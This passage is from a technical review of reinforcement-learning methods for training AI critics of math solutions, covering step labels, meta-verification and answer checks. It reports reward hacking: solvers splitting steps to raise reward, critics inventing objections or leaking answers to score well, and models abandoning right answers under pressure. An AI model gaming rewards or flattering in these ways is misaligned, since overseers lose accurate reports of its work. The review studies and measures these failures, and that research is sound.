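The last case is what they call sycophancy, giving up a right answer under pressure. Rewarding only the second answer hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B. After criticism it corrected 3.9% of its answers and spoiled 3.7%. With the four-way reward, it corrected 7.5% and spoiled 3.3%, and further changes to the weighting brought this to 8.1% and 1.7%. (The headline result, a net gain of 9 points, also includes a separate model that reconsiders the candidate answers at the end.)

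The scheme oddly rewards a model more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. Xu, Zhou and colleagues limit this incentive by training mainly on the second response. The 9B model's first answers didn't get worse.

### Leaked answers and second attempts

A critique can lead to a right answer without identifying the mistake. If the critic solves the problem itself and writes "the answer should be 204", the solver can copy the number. This is fine for someone who only wants the answer, but the refinement reward has then trained a second solver instead of a better checker of steps.

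Tang and colleagues instructed the critic in its prompt not to solve the problem or reveal any answer, and they removed from the imitation data critiques that risked giving away the solution. But the reward doesn't penalize critiques that reveal the answer. Such a critique could make all eight refinements succeed and earn the maximum reward of 2. They don't report how often the trained critic's comments contain the answer, so revealed answers could account for some or all of the 1.6 points.

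Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference solutions and had it rate 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs. It rated 93.3% of them high-quality. This is some evidence that the critiques were sensible, but Xi and colleagues didn't count how many of them leaked the answer.

The other possibility is that a second attempt helps regardless of the critique's content. In the same 600 cases, GPT-4o judged 3.8% of the verdicts wrong. Since every original solution was wrong, the critic had presumably approved the solutions in those cases, and the solver fixed them anyway. Results with an R1-distilled 7B solver on TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and math, are stronger evidence. The solver's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8% after it read critiques from the imitation-trained critic, whose verdicts were right only 24% of the time. Critique-RL raised verdict accuracy to 51%, but the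 solver reached only 30.4%, so most of its improvement over 21.6% seems to come from trying again.

ReCrit supports the same conclusion. Its challenges are fixed templates that oppose, question or support the first answer. They contain no information about the problem, so they can't leak anything, yet a trained model gained 6.4 points from answering again.

One round of solution, critique and refinement takes about three model outputs, so Xi and colleagues compared Critique-RL with a majority vote over three separate solutions from a solver trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH with the 7B models, Critique-RL scored 58.4% and the vote 52.4%, rising to 56.8% with twelve solutions. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but this is only a partial control for second attempts, because the voting solver starts afresh each time instead of revising an existing solution.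 SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself, is a closer comparison and scored 56.5%. Xi and colleagues also told the solver which answers were wrong, so that it revised only those. Critique-RL still beat the other critics, which suggests that its advice was better as well as its verdicts.

Xie and colleagues include a no-critique case only in a simulation, where every new attempt has the same assumed chance of success. A real test is needed to tell how many repairs the critiques added. The solver's first program was wrong on 92.12% of problems, and revision with the trained critic fixed 4.73 percentage points of these, a repair rate of 5.1%. A fresh attempt at a random problem succeeds 7.9% of the time, and presumably less often on problems the solver has already failed. If that lower rate is 1%, the critiques led to many more repairs. If it is 5%, they added almost none, and the benefit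 came from the solver breaking fewer working programs.

The RefCritic ablation avoids part of this problem, because the solver gets a second attempt under both critics. Second attempts alone can't explain the 1.6-point difference unless the combined reward led the critic to reject more solutions, which that reward encourages. One direct test would give the solver the same rejected solutions with only the message "this is wrong, try again". Another would discard every critique that contains the reference answer. Tang and colleagues report neither.

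## The case for giving the critic a label for every step

Rewards for verdicts and repairs are indirect. A critic that checks steps well should earn them, but a critic can also earn them by guessing the verdict or giving the solver the answer. If the critic's job is to locate errors, the obvious alternative is to reward it for doing so. The 17-step critique from RL Tango would then have earned nothing, because it put the first error at step 11 instead of step 12.

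Human step labels, such as those in PRM800K, are scarce, so many researchers derive Monte Carlo step labels from answer checks. This method still depends on reference answers, but it gets much more information from each one.

### From answer checks to step labels

In the best-known early version, *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, they cut the solution off after the step, had another model (the completer) finish it several times, and ran the answer check on every completion.

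Take the solution that evaluates 0^(5^6431564) as 1 instead of 0. Suppose the completer makes eight attempts after each step, with these results:

| Solution kept up to | Right final answers | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0: the exponent is a huge positive integer | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Step 1: a positive integer to the power 0 is 1, so the expression equals 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
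| Step 2: the answer is 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does. The fall from 6 of 8 correct completions to 0 of 8 points to an error in step 1, whereas the outcome label doesn't show which step went wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step, and trained a process reward model on the hard labels. To test the labels, they annotated 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With four completions per step from a 70B completer, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because the completer had more chances to reach the right answer from a wrong step. If each completion from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the step is labelled correct 34% of the time with four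 completions and 57% with eight.

### Rewarding the position of the first error

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used step labels to train a critic that writes out its reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose critiques mostly repeated each step and approved it.

Yang and colleagues first built about 4,500 long critiques for the student model to imitate. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticised solutions from PRM800K one step at a time. It then examined each step again, either by another method or by looking for mistakes in its first critique. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 of these second critiques per step and picked one whose judgement matched the human label. They kept a solution only if every step had a match, and had the model merge each pair of critiques into one. For 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps in the final set, the first critique had missed the error and the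 second caught it, so the student also saw examples of a critic correcting its earlier judgement.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed. The critic ends each critique with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right, and earns 1 only if this matches the label. Yang and colleagues trained one version on 40,700 human-labelled examples from PRM800K and another on 14,200 examples that they labelled automatically, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the completer. For a solution with a wrong final answer, they took a step as the first error if it met two conditions:

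- Every completion from that step, and from each later step, fails.
- More than half of the completions from each earlier step succeed.

Success rates of 7/8, 6/8, 0/8 and 0/8 put the first error at step 3. With 7/8, 3/8, 0/8 and 0/8, the solution would be discarded because the first error may be at step 2, whereas Math-Shepherd's hard labels would put the error at step 3 in both cases. A solution with a correct final answer counts as sound only if more than half of the completions from every intermediate step succeed.

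The table gives F1 averaged over six test sets (the four parts of ProcessBench and two others), then over ProcessBench alone. The last two columns are percentages for the hardest part of ProcessBench.

| Version of the critic | F1, six sets | ProcessBench F1 | Omni-MATH: first errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1 | 32.7 | 15.4 | 80.9 |
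| After imitation | 54.1 | 52.4 | 30.2 | 75.1 |
| Then automatic labels | 63.5 | 61.9 | 45.8 | 64.3 |
| Then human labels | 67.1 | 66.3 | 48.0 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the six-set average by 9.4 points with automatic labels and 13.0 with human ones. The automatic labels thus gave about 70% of the gain from human labels, with about a third as many examples. That is a good result for labels that required no human time, although both versions had already been trained on critiques that Yang and colleagues filtered with human labels.

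The two training sets also differ in size and in their problems, so the remaining 3.6-point gap doesn't measure the noise in the automatic labels. The human-labelled set, PRM800K, consists of solutions to MATH problems, and the version trained on it had its largest lead, 7.0 points, on the MATH part of ProcessBench. On one of the two sets of grade-school problems, the two versions scored almost the same. A fair test would use both kinds of label on the same solutions.

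The last column does suggest a fault in the automatic labels. After training on them, the critic rejected more than a third of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with a quarter after imitation. This could happen if the 7B completer often failed after correct steps on hard problems, since the critic would learn to reject those steps. But training on human labels also made the critic reject more sound solutions, so the completer's failures can't be the whole explanation.

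Neither version scores much higher than what was already available in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted as a critic without special training, averaged 63.4 on the same six sets. It was less useful for testing refinement because it often went on to solve the problem and state the answer, even though Yang and colleagues had told it to stop at the first error, so they reported its refinement results separately. Refinement with the critic trained on human labels raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 77.0% to 82.0%.

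Rewarding the critic for the position of the error also leaves its explanation unchecked, as the paper's opening example unintentionally shows. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, sets 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. This claim is true. Since x is even, (y/2)² = x + 3 is odd, so y is twice an odd number, and both y − 2 and y + 2 are multiples of 4. The trained critic rejects the step on the grounds that y only has to be even, and Yang and colleagues present this as a successful detection. The step may deserve criticism for skipping the argument, but the critic's objection is false, and the reward would still be 1 as long as the label is step 2.

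### Judging one step at a time

In DeepCritic, a whole critique still shares one reward, so training reinforces or discourages its good and bad judgements together. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes every step a separate task. The critic reads the problem, the earlier reasoning and one new step, then reasons about that step and judges it. It receives a reward of 1 if its judgement matches the step's Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares only critiques of the same step.

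Line breaks are a poor way to divide a solution into steps for labeling, because they often separate a sentence from the equation it introduces. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained the solver to divide its own reasoning into chunks, each with one purpose. These larger chunks are easier to judge on their own, and labeling them takes less work because there are fewer of them.

They also tried labels that depend on progress. One, like GenPRM's, passes a chunk only if the ratio of the success rate after it to the rate before it exceeds a threshold. A threshold of exactly 1 would be harsh, because with eight completions to estimate each rate, sampling noise alone would fail more than half of the chunks that leave the true success rate unchanged.

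Unequal numbers of right and wrong labels caused another problem. For a 1.5B solver, 70.2% of the hard labels were "right", so a critic could earn an average reward of 0.70 by approving every step. In early experiments, this imbalance sometimes led the critic to approve most steps. Xiong and colleagues fixed this by discarding surplus "right" examples until there were equal numbers of each label.

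They report that their critic judges steps more accurately than scorers trained by supervised learning. They also argue that explicit step labels are essential for training the best generative critics, and they criticise RL Tango for assuming that a critic rewarded only for its verdicts will learn to check steps by itself. Their claim was reasonable in August 2025, when RL Tango's 43.9 on ProcessBench was the main evidence for that assumption. The claim is much harder to defend now that TIPS has reached 77.7 and 85.2 with verdict-only rewards, even allowing for its newer starting models.

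### The chance of success is not correctness

One objection to Monte Carlo labels is that they depend on how well the completer does after a step, which has no bearing on whether the step is correct. A wrong step can be labeled "right" because a strong completer recovers from it, and a right step can be labeled "wrong" because a weak completer fails afterwards. If 10% of completions succeed, eight attempts give the label "right" 57% of the time and "wrong" 43%, whether or not the step is correct.

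Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran the most informative test. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once with completions and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct prompted as a critic, and trained a 7B process reward model on each set. For comparison, they trained a third on the human labels of PRM800K. These are the ProcessBench F1 scores:

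| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Prompted critic | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels worked best on grade-school problems and very badly on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on them accepted only 41.3% of sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on the prompted critic's labels. One would expect this if completers often fail on hard problems even after correct steps. The human labels did much better on OlympiadBench, although they cover only MATH problems.

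The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the models to choose among eight solutions. The selected answers were right 65.9% of the time with models trained on Monte Carlo labels and 64.9% with models trained on human ones. The difference is small, and a simple majority vote beat both at 66.2%. But the direction fits the objection, because a model that has learned to predict success should be relatively good at picking right answers, even if it is bad at finding errors.

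Performance fell as Zhang and colleagues raised the cutoff for counting a step as right, in increments of 1/8, from more than 1/8 of completions succeeding to more than 7/8. A stricter cutoff rejects more wrong steps that the completer recovers from, but it also rejects more right steps after which the completer often makes mistakes.

These results come from models that score steps without writing out their reasoning. DeepCritic reached 61.9 on ProcessBench with automatic labels, so such labels can still help a critic that reasons in writing, is first trained on good critiques, and then trains only on clear cases. Automatic labels look much worse as the sole source of supervision.

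### Combining labels and voting on them

Defenders of automatic labels reply that the noise is tolerable if a second source can catch it. Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering, keeping a solution only when the completions and the prompted critic agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A model trained on these located errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the prompted critic's labels. *R-PRM* (2025) also credits the combination with reducing noise, but describes the shortage of good step-level data as unsolved.

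The comparison leaves some doubt about what the completions contributed, since the prompted critic's labels did about as well without them. The final models are better evidence for the filter. Zhang and colleagues labelled a larger set, filtered it and trained models that scored 73.5 with 7B parameters and 78.3 with 72B. The prompted critic scored 61.2, so the models evidently learned more from the filtered labels than they could have by matching its average critique. But the filter still requires a capable critic, and it probably discards many of the hardest solutions, where the critic and the completions are most likely to disagree.

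*ScalePRM* uses neither reference answers nor completions. Qwen3-32B checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides the label of every step. One of the 16 critiques that matches the vote on every step is then used to train a 14B critic with supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. Because the votes are about the step itself, a step isn't labeled wrong merely because a solver later makes a mistake.

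Training on the voted labels gave a ProcessBench F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for labels from a single check and 66.4 for labels from a checker that could see the reference answer. Seeing the answer can mislead a checker into approving flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong. The developers labelled 788 steps by hand. The voted labels matched the hand labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single check.

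Voting removes only the mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If a single check were right about every step with 76% probability and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. The observed 89% suggests that the checker repeats many of its mistakes, and more votes won't remove those.

The version that scored 67.5 outputs step labels without explanations. Surprisingly, a version that also learned to write explanations scored only 65.7, even though written reasoning had helped GenPRM by 15 points. The explanations were more useful for training a solver. A solver rewarded by the verdicts of the version with explanations averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.1% using the version without them and 43.9% using the answer check.

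When the step labels were used to reward the solver, it learned to raise its reward by changing how it divided solutions into steps. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps marked right, the solver split simple arithmetic into many easy steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Under RL Tango's formula, which divides each step's reward by the number of steps, the solver instead put its whole solution into one step. The developers had to add penalties on the number of steps to prevent this.

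### What the labels cost

An outcome label needs one comparison and no further text from a model. Monte Carlo labels need new completions from every step. For a solution with K steps and M completions per step, the completer writes about

M × (K − 1) / 2

times as much text as the original solution, because the average completion covers half of it. With eight steps and eight completions, that is 28 solutions' worth of text. If a solution has 500 tokens, labelling it takes about 14,000 tokens, roughly the length of eight critiques by the Instruct version of TIPS. Adding step labels to that kind of training might therefore double the amount of text the models have to generate, which is a manageable cost.

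Labelling long solutions requires generating much more text. With eight completions per step, labelling one of the roughly 250-step solutions in Stepwise Think-Critique would take nearly a thousand solutions' worth. Using larger chunks, like those in StepWiser, would reduce this, but the labels would locate errors less precisely. Researchers can also reuse the labels if they train on a fixed set of solutions, but a critic that trains alongside an improving solver, as in RL Tango, needs new labels for every batch.

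Whether labeling every step is worthwhile probably depends on the starting model. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS, it eventually got worse at locating errors while its verdicts kept improving. Rewarding the critic for correctly locating the first error guards against this, to the extent that the labels are accurate. DeepCritic started from the same model and improved substantially with both kinds of step label. But Yang and colleagues didn't train a version on the same solutions with the verdict-agreement reward, so their results don't show how much of the improvement required step labels.

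## The case for checking the critique itself

In DeepCritic, even a critic with a correct label for the first wrong step could earn full reward for rejecting that step on false grounds. Rewards for verdicts and repairs don't test the critic's objections either. Some researchers therefore have a second model read the critique and judge whether the errors it names exist and justify its verdict, a check known as meta-verification. (Bao and colleagues' penalty for hallucinatory critiques catches only some invented errors.)

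### The loophole in scoring proofs

The best-known example is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek's proof-writing system from November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scores 0.

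The critic reads a proof without a reference solution, summarizes any issues it finds, and gives one of the same three scores. Its first reward was

R = R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the critic's score and s is the experts'. R_format is 1 if the critique contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof that the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

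Shao and colleagues point out that this reward doesn't depend on whether the issues are real. When a proof is flawed, the critic can earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the issues. To close this loophole, they had experts rate the critiques themselves and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The ratings follow these rules:

- 0 if every defect that the critique names is invented or wrongly analysed.
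- 0.5 if only some of the defects are, or if the defects hold up but the critique contains other misstatements or gives a score that doesn't match them.
- 1 in all other cases.

The critic's new reward is

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

Suppose a proof concludes that √2 + √3 is irrational because the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational. The conclusion is true, but the rule is false (√2 and −√2 add up to 0), so the experts score the proof 0. A critique also scores it 0, but for the wrong reason: it says the proof assumes √2 = √3, which the proof never does. Under the first reward, this critique earns 1 × 1 = 1. The meta-verifier should rate it 0 because the only defect it names doesn't exist, so under the new reward it earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A critique that names both the false rule and the nonexistent assumption earns 0.5.

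The extra factor favours critiques with real objections over those with invented ones, so the critic can learn even from a group in which every critique gives the right score. The repair term in RefCritic also makes this possible.

Meta-verification may make the critic more lenient. By rule, a critique that names no defects passes meta-verification even if the proof has obvious errors, so only R_score penalises a missed error. Suppose a proof deserves 0 with probability q and otherwise deserves 1, and the critic's objections to flawed proofs are found valid 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.6q for rejecting the proof and 1 − q for approving it, so rejection is better rewarded only when q exceeds 0.625. Without meta-verification the threshold is 0.5, and RefCritic's reward for repairs lowered it.

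Shao and colleagues report that the average rating of the critiques on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic may have become more lenient, but they found that it predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

The solver is also trained to assess its own proofs accurately, using the same idea. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic easily found flaws. In training, the proof's score therefore counts for 76% of the solver's reward and the quality of its self-assessment for 24%. A solver that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns 0.

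### What carries over to answer-checked critics

Experts scored the proofs and rated the critiques, so none of these labels comes from an answer check. But critics trained on outcome labels have the same loophole, and multiplying the verdict reward by a rating of the critique is a remedy for them too.

The ratings are harder to replace because an answer check can show that a solution is wrong, but not whether a particular objection to it is true. A developer still needs experts or a strong model to rate critiques. Multiplying the rewards also can't correct a bad outcome label. If a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, a critic that rightly rejects it still earns 0, even if its critique is good. Expert scores avoid this problem because they cover the reasoning.

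Better evidence that verdict-only training damages a critic's reasons comes from another field, where models judge which of two responses to a request is better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human judges' explanations into separate points and measured how many a model also raised. In one example, the better set of advertisements kept to a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 identified that the other set exceeded the limit. The smaller o3-mini chose the same winner but cited its emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters as strengths, and raised none of the human judges' four points.

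As the model trained on verdicts alone, it gave a smaller share of the reasons that human judges had given. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons, that share rose from 25% to 37%. Verdicts also improved by an average of 5 points on two benchmarks. However, preferences offer more superficial cues than math does, and a model can have good reasons that the human judges didn't mention. TIPS improved at locating math errors with only a verdict reward, so reasons don't inevitably get worse.

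Two related methods reward both the verdict and the reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model accepts the reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (2026) ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, and ranks judgements with the same outcome by the quality of their reasoning. It doesn't use reference explanations, so it is easier to apply where no expert has written any.

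### Automatic labels for new proofs

As DeepSeek's solver improved, its errors became subtler and the experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several critiques of each proof as a guide, then automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports an issue, the model writes m meta-verifications. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
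3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

Suppose the critic finds the flaw in a bad proof 20% of the time and invents a flaw in a good proof 10% of the time. Over eight independent critiques, it will find the real flaw at least once in 83% of bad proofs, but it will also invent at least one flaw in about 57% of good ones. Now suppose meta-verification confirms 90% of real flaws and only 10% of invented ones. With k = 1, the procedure still catches 80% of the bad proofs but wrongly marks down only about 8% of the good ones.

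This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figure. However, if the critic misses a flaw every time, the proof gets a 1, and the next version of the critic learns to approve the flawed proof.

### A critic compared with expert annotations

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a benchmark of university-level proofs and a critic trained in a way that makes meta-verification easier. Experts annotated about 2,000 proofs, recording the first fatal error, any minor errors before it and an explanation. During training, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with these notes, so it doesn't have to work out whether an objection is valid. Its assessments agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time.

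The critic earns 1 if it finds all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few false objections, and 0.5 if it rejects a flawed proof for poor reasons. A wrong verdict on the whole proof earns 0. For a proof with one fatal error, the different rewards compare as follows:

| Critique | Verdict only | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
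| Rejects the proof and names the fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the fatal error and one invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof and names only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Kong and colleagues' reward, a critic that correctly guesses that a proof is flawed but invents the error still gets half the maximum reward. This discourages invented errors less than DeepSeek's reward does, but it gives the critic something to learn from when it can't yet find the fatal error.

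Kong and colleagues also score other models' critiques on this scale. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs in a set of 888, but its score on flawed proofs fell to 55.1 once its reasons counted. It therefore averaged about 0.75 credit per correct rejection. That average doesn't show how many rejections rested on bad reasons, since the model could get the same average by always finding the main error and missing minor ones.

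### Training and repetition

After training, the critic examines each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the critic accepts it every time. Kong and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on 94 held-out proofs. The two percentages in the table concern only the verdict on the whole proof, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
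|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (Intern-S2-Preview-35B) | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Trained with meta-verification | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as sound examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| With eight passes | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Of the 20.6-point gain, training on verdicts accounts for 4.9 points, meta-verification for 2.6, better training data for 10.1 and repetition for 3.0. With meta-verification, the critic rejected 4.8 percentage points more of the flawed proofs without accepting a smaller share of the sound ones, so meta-verification didn't make this critic more lenient. But the set has only 94 proofs, so 4.8 points is fewer than five proofs. The comparison also measures verdicts, while the meta-verification reward is meant to improve the reasons, and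 Kong and colleagues don't report how much the reasons improved.

The finished critic did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6, and would have done so with a single pass. However, it had the advantage of a reference solution in its prompt when one was available. It had also trained on other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, so it had probably seen some of the test problems before.

Checking a proof repeatedly can help even without training the critic. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models check each proof several times and rejected it if any pass found a flaw. With 12 passes, balanced F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.52 to 0.77 for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. A majority vote hardly helped. If only two of eight passes find an error, a majority vote accepts the proof, while the pessimistic rule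 rejects it.

Twelve passes use about twelve times as many tokens as one. Huang and colleagues reduced the number of tokens by checking the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stopping once they found a flaw. GPT-5-mini scored 0.85 this way, using a fifth of the tokens that 12 full passes used. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.79, slightly better than with 12 full passes, using less than a third of the tokens.

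The untrained models gained much more from repeated passes than Kong and colleagues' trained critic did, although the tests and the number of passes differ. One likely reason is that the trained critic tends to reach the same verdict each time. A single pass rejects 77.0% of flawed proofs, so eight independent passes would reject nearly all of them, but they would also accept only about 19% of sound proofs. In fact, eight passes reject 85.0% of flawed proofs and accept 79.4% of sound ones, which shows that the passes mostly agree, including when they are wrong. Kong and colleagues don't report eight-pass results for the untrained model or the version trained on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of training would remain if every version had eight passes.

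The pessimistic rule also makes invented errors more harmful, because a single one is enough to reject a sound proof. Huang and colleagues manually reviewed cases in which a model rejected a proof that the benchmark labels sound. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense. For GPT-5, only two of 20 were, while nine identified critical errors that the human graders had missed and nine concerned minor issues. A weak critic's objections therefore need filtering before repetition is safe. A strong critic may need much less filtering, and rewarding it for matching the experts' scores could even penalize it for correct objections.

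### Errors in the second checker

The meta-verifier's rating of DeepSeek's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same meta-verifier supplied part of the training reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that using the same family of judges for training and final evaluation makes the test circular. The critic may have learned to avoid inventing errors, or to phrase invented errors so that the meta-verifier accepts them. Blind expert ratings of critiques from before and after training would distinguish between these explanations, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

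Experts did grade the finished system's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The system refined its best candidate proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 separate checks. The proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64, so the model's approval was evidently some indication of correctness on hard problems. But there are no results for a system trained without meta-verification, so we can't tell how much of this success depended on meta-verification.

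A second checker also needs its own labels and makes its own mistakes. Kong and colleagues report 96.7% agreement for a model that can read the experts' notes, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a model can judge an objection without them.

Shao and colleagues reply that reviewing an issue someone has already named is easier than finding one from scratch, and that models can learn to do it with less training data. This is plausible. To reject the objection that the irrationality proof assumes √2 = √3, a reviewer only has to look for that assumption. DeepCritic's complaint about the perfect square is harder to reject, because it sounds reasonable and the reviewer has to work out that y must be twice an odd number to see that it is false. A meta-verifier that can't do this algebra may accept the objection.

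*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 32 people. On multiple-choice school math questions, participants were right 66% of the time when answering directly, 83% after comparing two other people's answers, and 91% after also comparing two critiques of those answers. Part of this improvement comes from seeing more attempts. When the researchers used majority votes to equalise total effort, the figures were 82%, 87% and 91%.

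The benefit was smaller on harder questions with answers and critiques written by Qwen2.5-72B, where people were right 69% of the time after reading the answers and 70% after also reading critiques. Wen and colleagues also found that the AI models of early 2025 had notable limitations in criticising critiques. The study's participants chose an answer to the original question rather than judging whether a named error exists, so the experiment supports DeepSeek's reply only indirectly.

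Another option is to reduce what the second checker has to judge. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a critic for images and text, replaces written explanations with error locations that a fixed rule can check. It reports less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task) and better verdicts when the verdict and the location are trained with separate objectives. In math, the closest equivalent is DeepCritic's reward for identifying the first wrong step, which a critic can still earn with a false objection.

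## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, and the penalty for saying so

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 16/65 into 1/5. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the 16/64 cancellation as an example of a false-positive solution.

Real cases are usually longer. In one printed example, a model has to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an olympiad equation. After two wrong guesses, it writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, and tests it only for n = 1. In a last check, it computes f(f(n)) as n² and finds that the equation fails, but it gives the pair as its answer anyway. The answer matches the reference answer, so the answer check labels the whole solution "right".

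A critic that rejects this solution has good reasons, and meta-verification would confirm them. The verdict-agreement reward still gives it 0.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose a critic has to judge the whole solution, as in RL Tango and AgentV-RL, and writes eight critiques of the 16/64 solution. In two of them, it points out that cancelling digits isn't valid and rejects the solution. In the other six, it misses the flaw and accepts the solution. The outcome label is "right", so accepting earns a reward of 1 and rejecting earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75, which gives the two good critiques an advantage of −0.75 and the six bad ones +0.25. GRPO makes every sentence of the good critiques less probable, including the one that identifies the error.

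The penalty's effect depends on how often the critic catches the flaw. If all eight critiques miss it, the rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing. If six catch it, those six get −0.25 and the two that miss it get +0.75. The penalty therefore starts to matter only once the critic is good enough to find such flaws.

To see what this costs over a whole training set, suppose that half of the solutions have right answers and half have wrong ones. Every solution with a wrong answer contains a flaw, and so does a share f of the solutions with right answers. A perfect judge of answers always earns 1. A perfect judge of reasoning earns 1 on every solution with a wrong answer, but on the others it earns 1 only when the reasoning is sound. Its average reward is

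½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − f) = 1 − f/2

| f | Perfect judge of answers | Perfect judge of reasoning | Share of flawed solutions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.975 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.80 | 71% |

The last column equals 1/(1 + f), which is above one half for any f below 100%, so most flawed solutions have wrong answers. This limits the damage, because a critic that finds a flaw but can't tell whether the final answer is right should still reject the solution. Rejection stops being the better choice only when the critic also has reason to think the answer is right, for instance because it has solved the problem itself. A weak critic can therefore learn to look for flaws even when f is 40%, while a strong one can get more reward by checking the answer and ignoring the reasoning.

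### How often it happens

In an early study, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) read answers from Minerva, a math model Google built in 2022, to 100 random MATH questions, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. They estimated that about 8% of right answers came from incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The 30% figure is based on very few solutions, because this version of Minerva solved only 27.6% of MATH questions overall.

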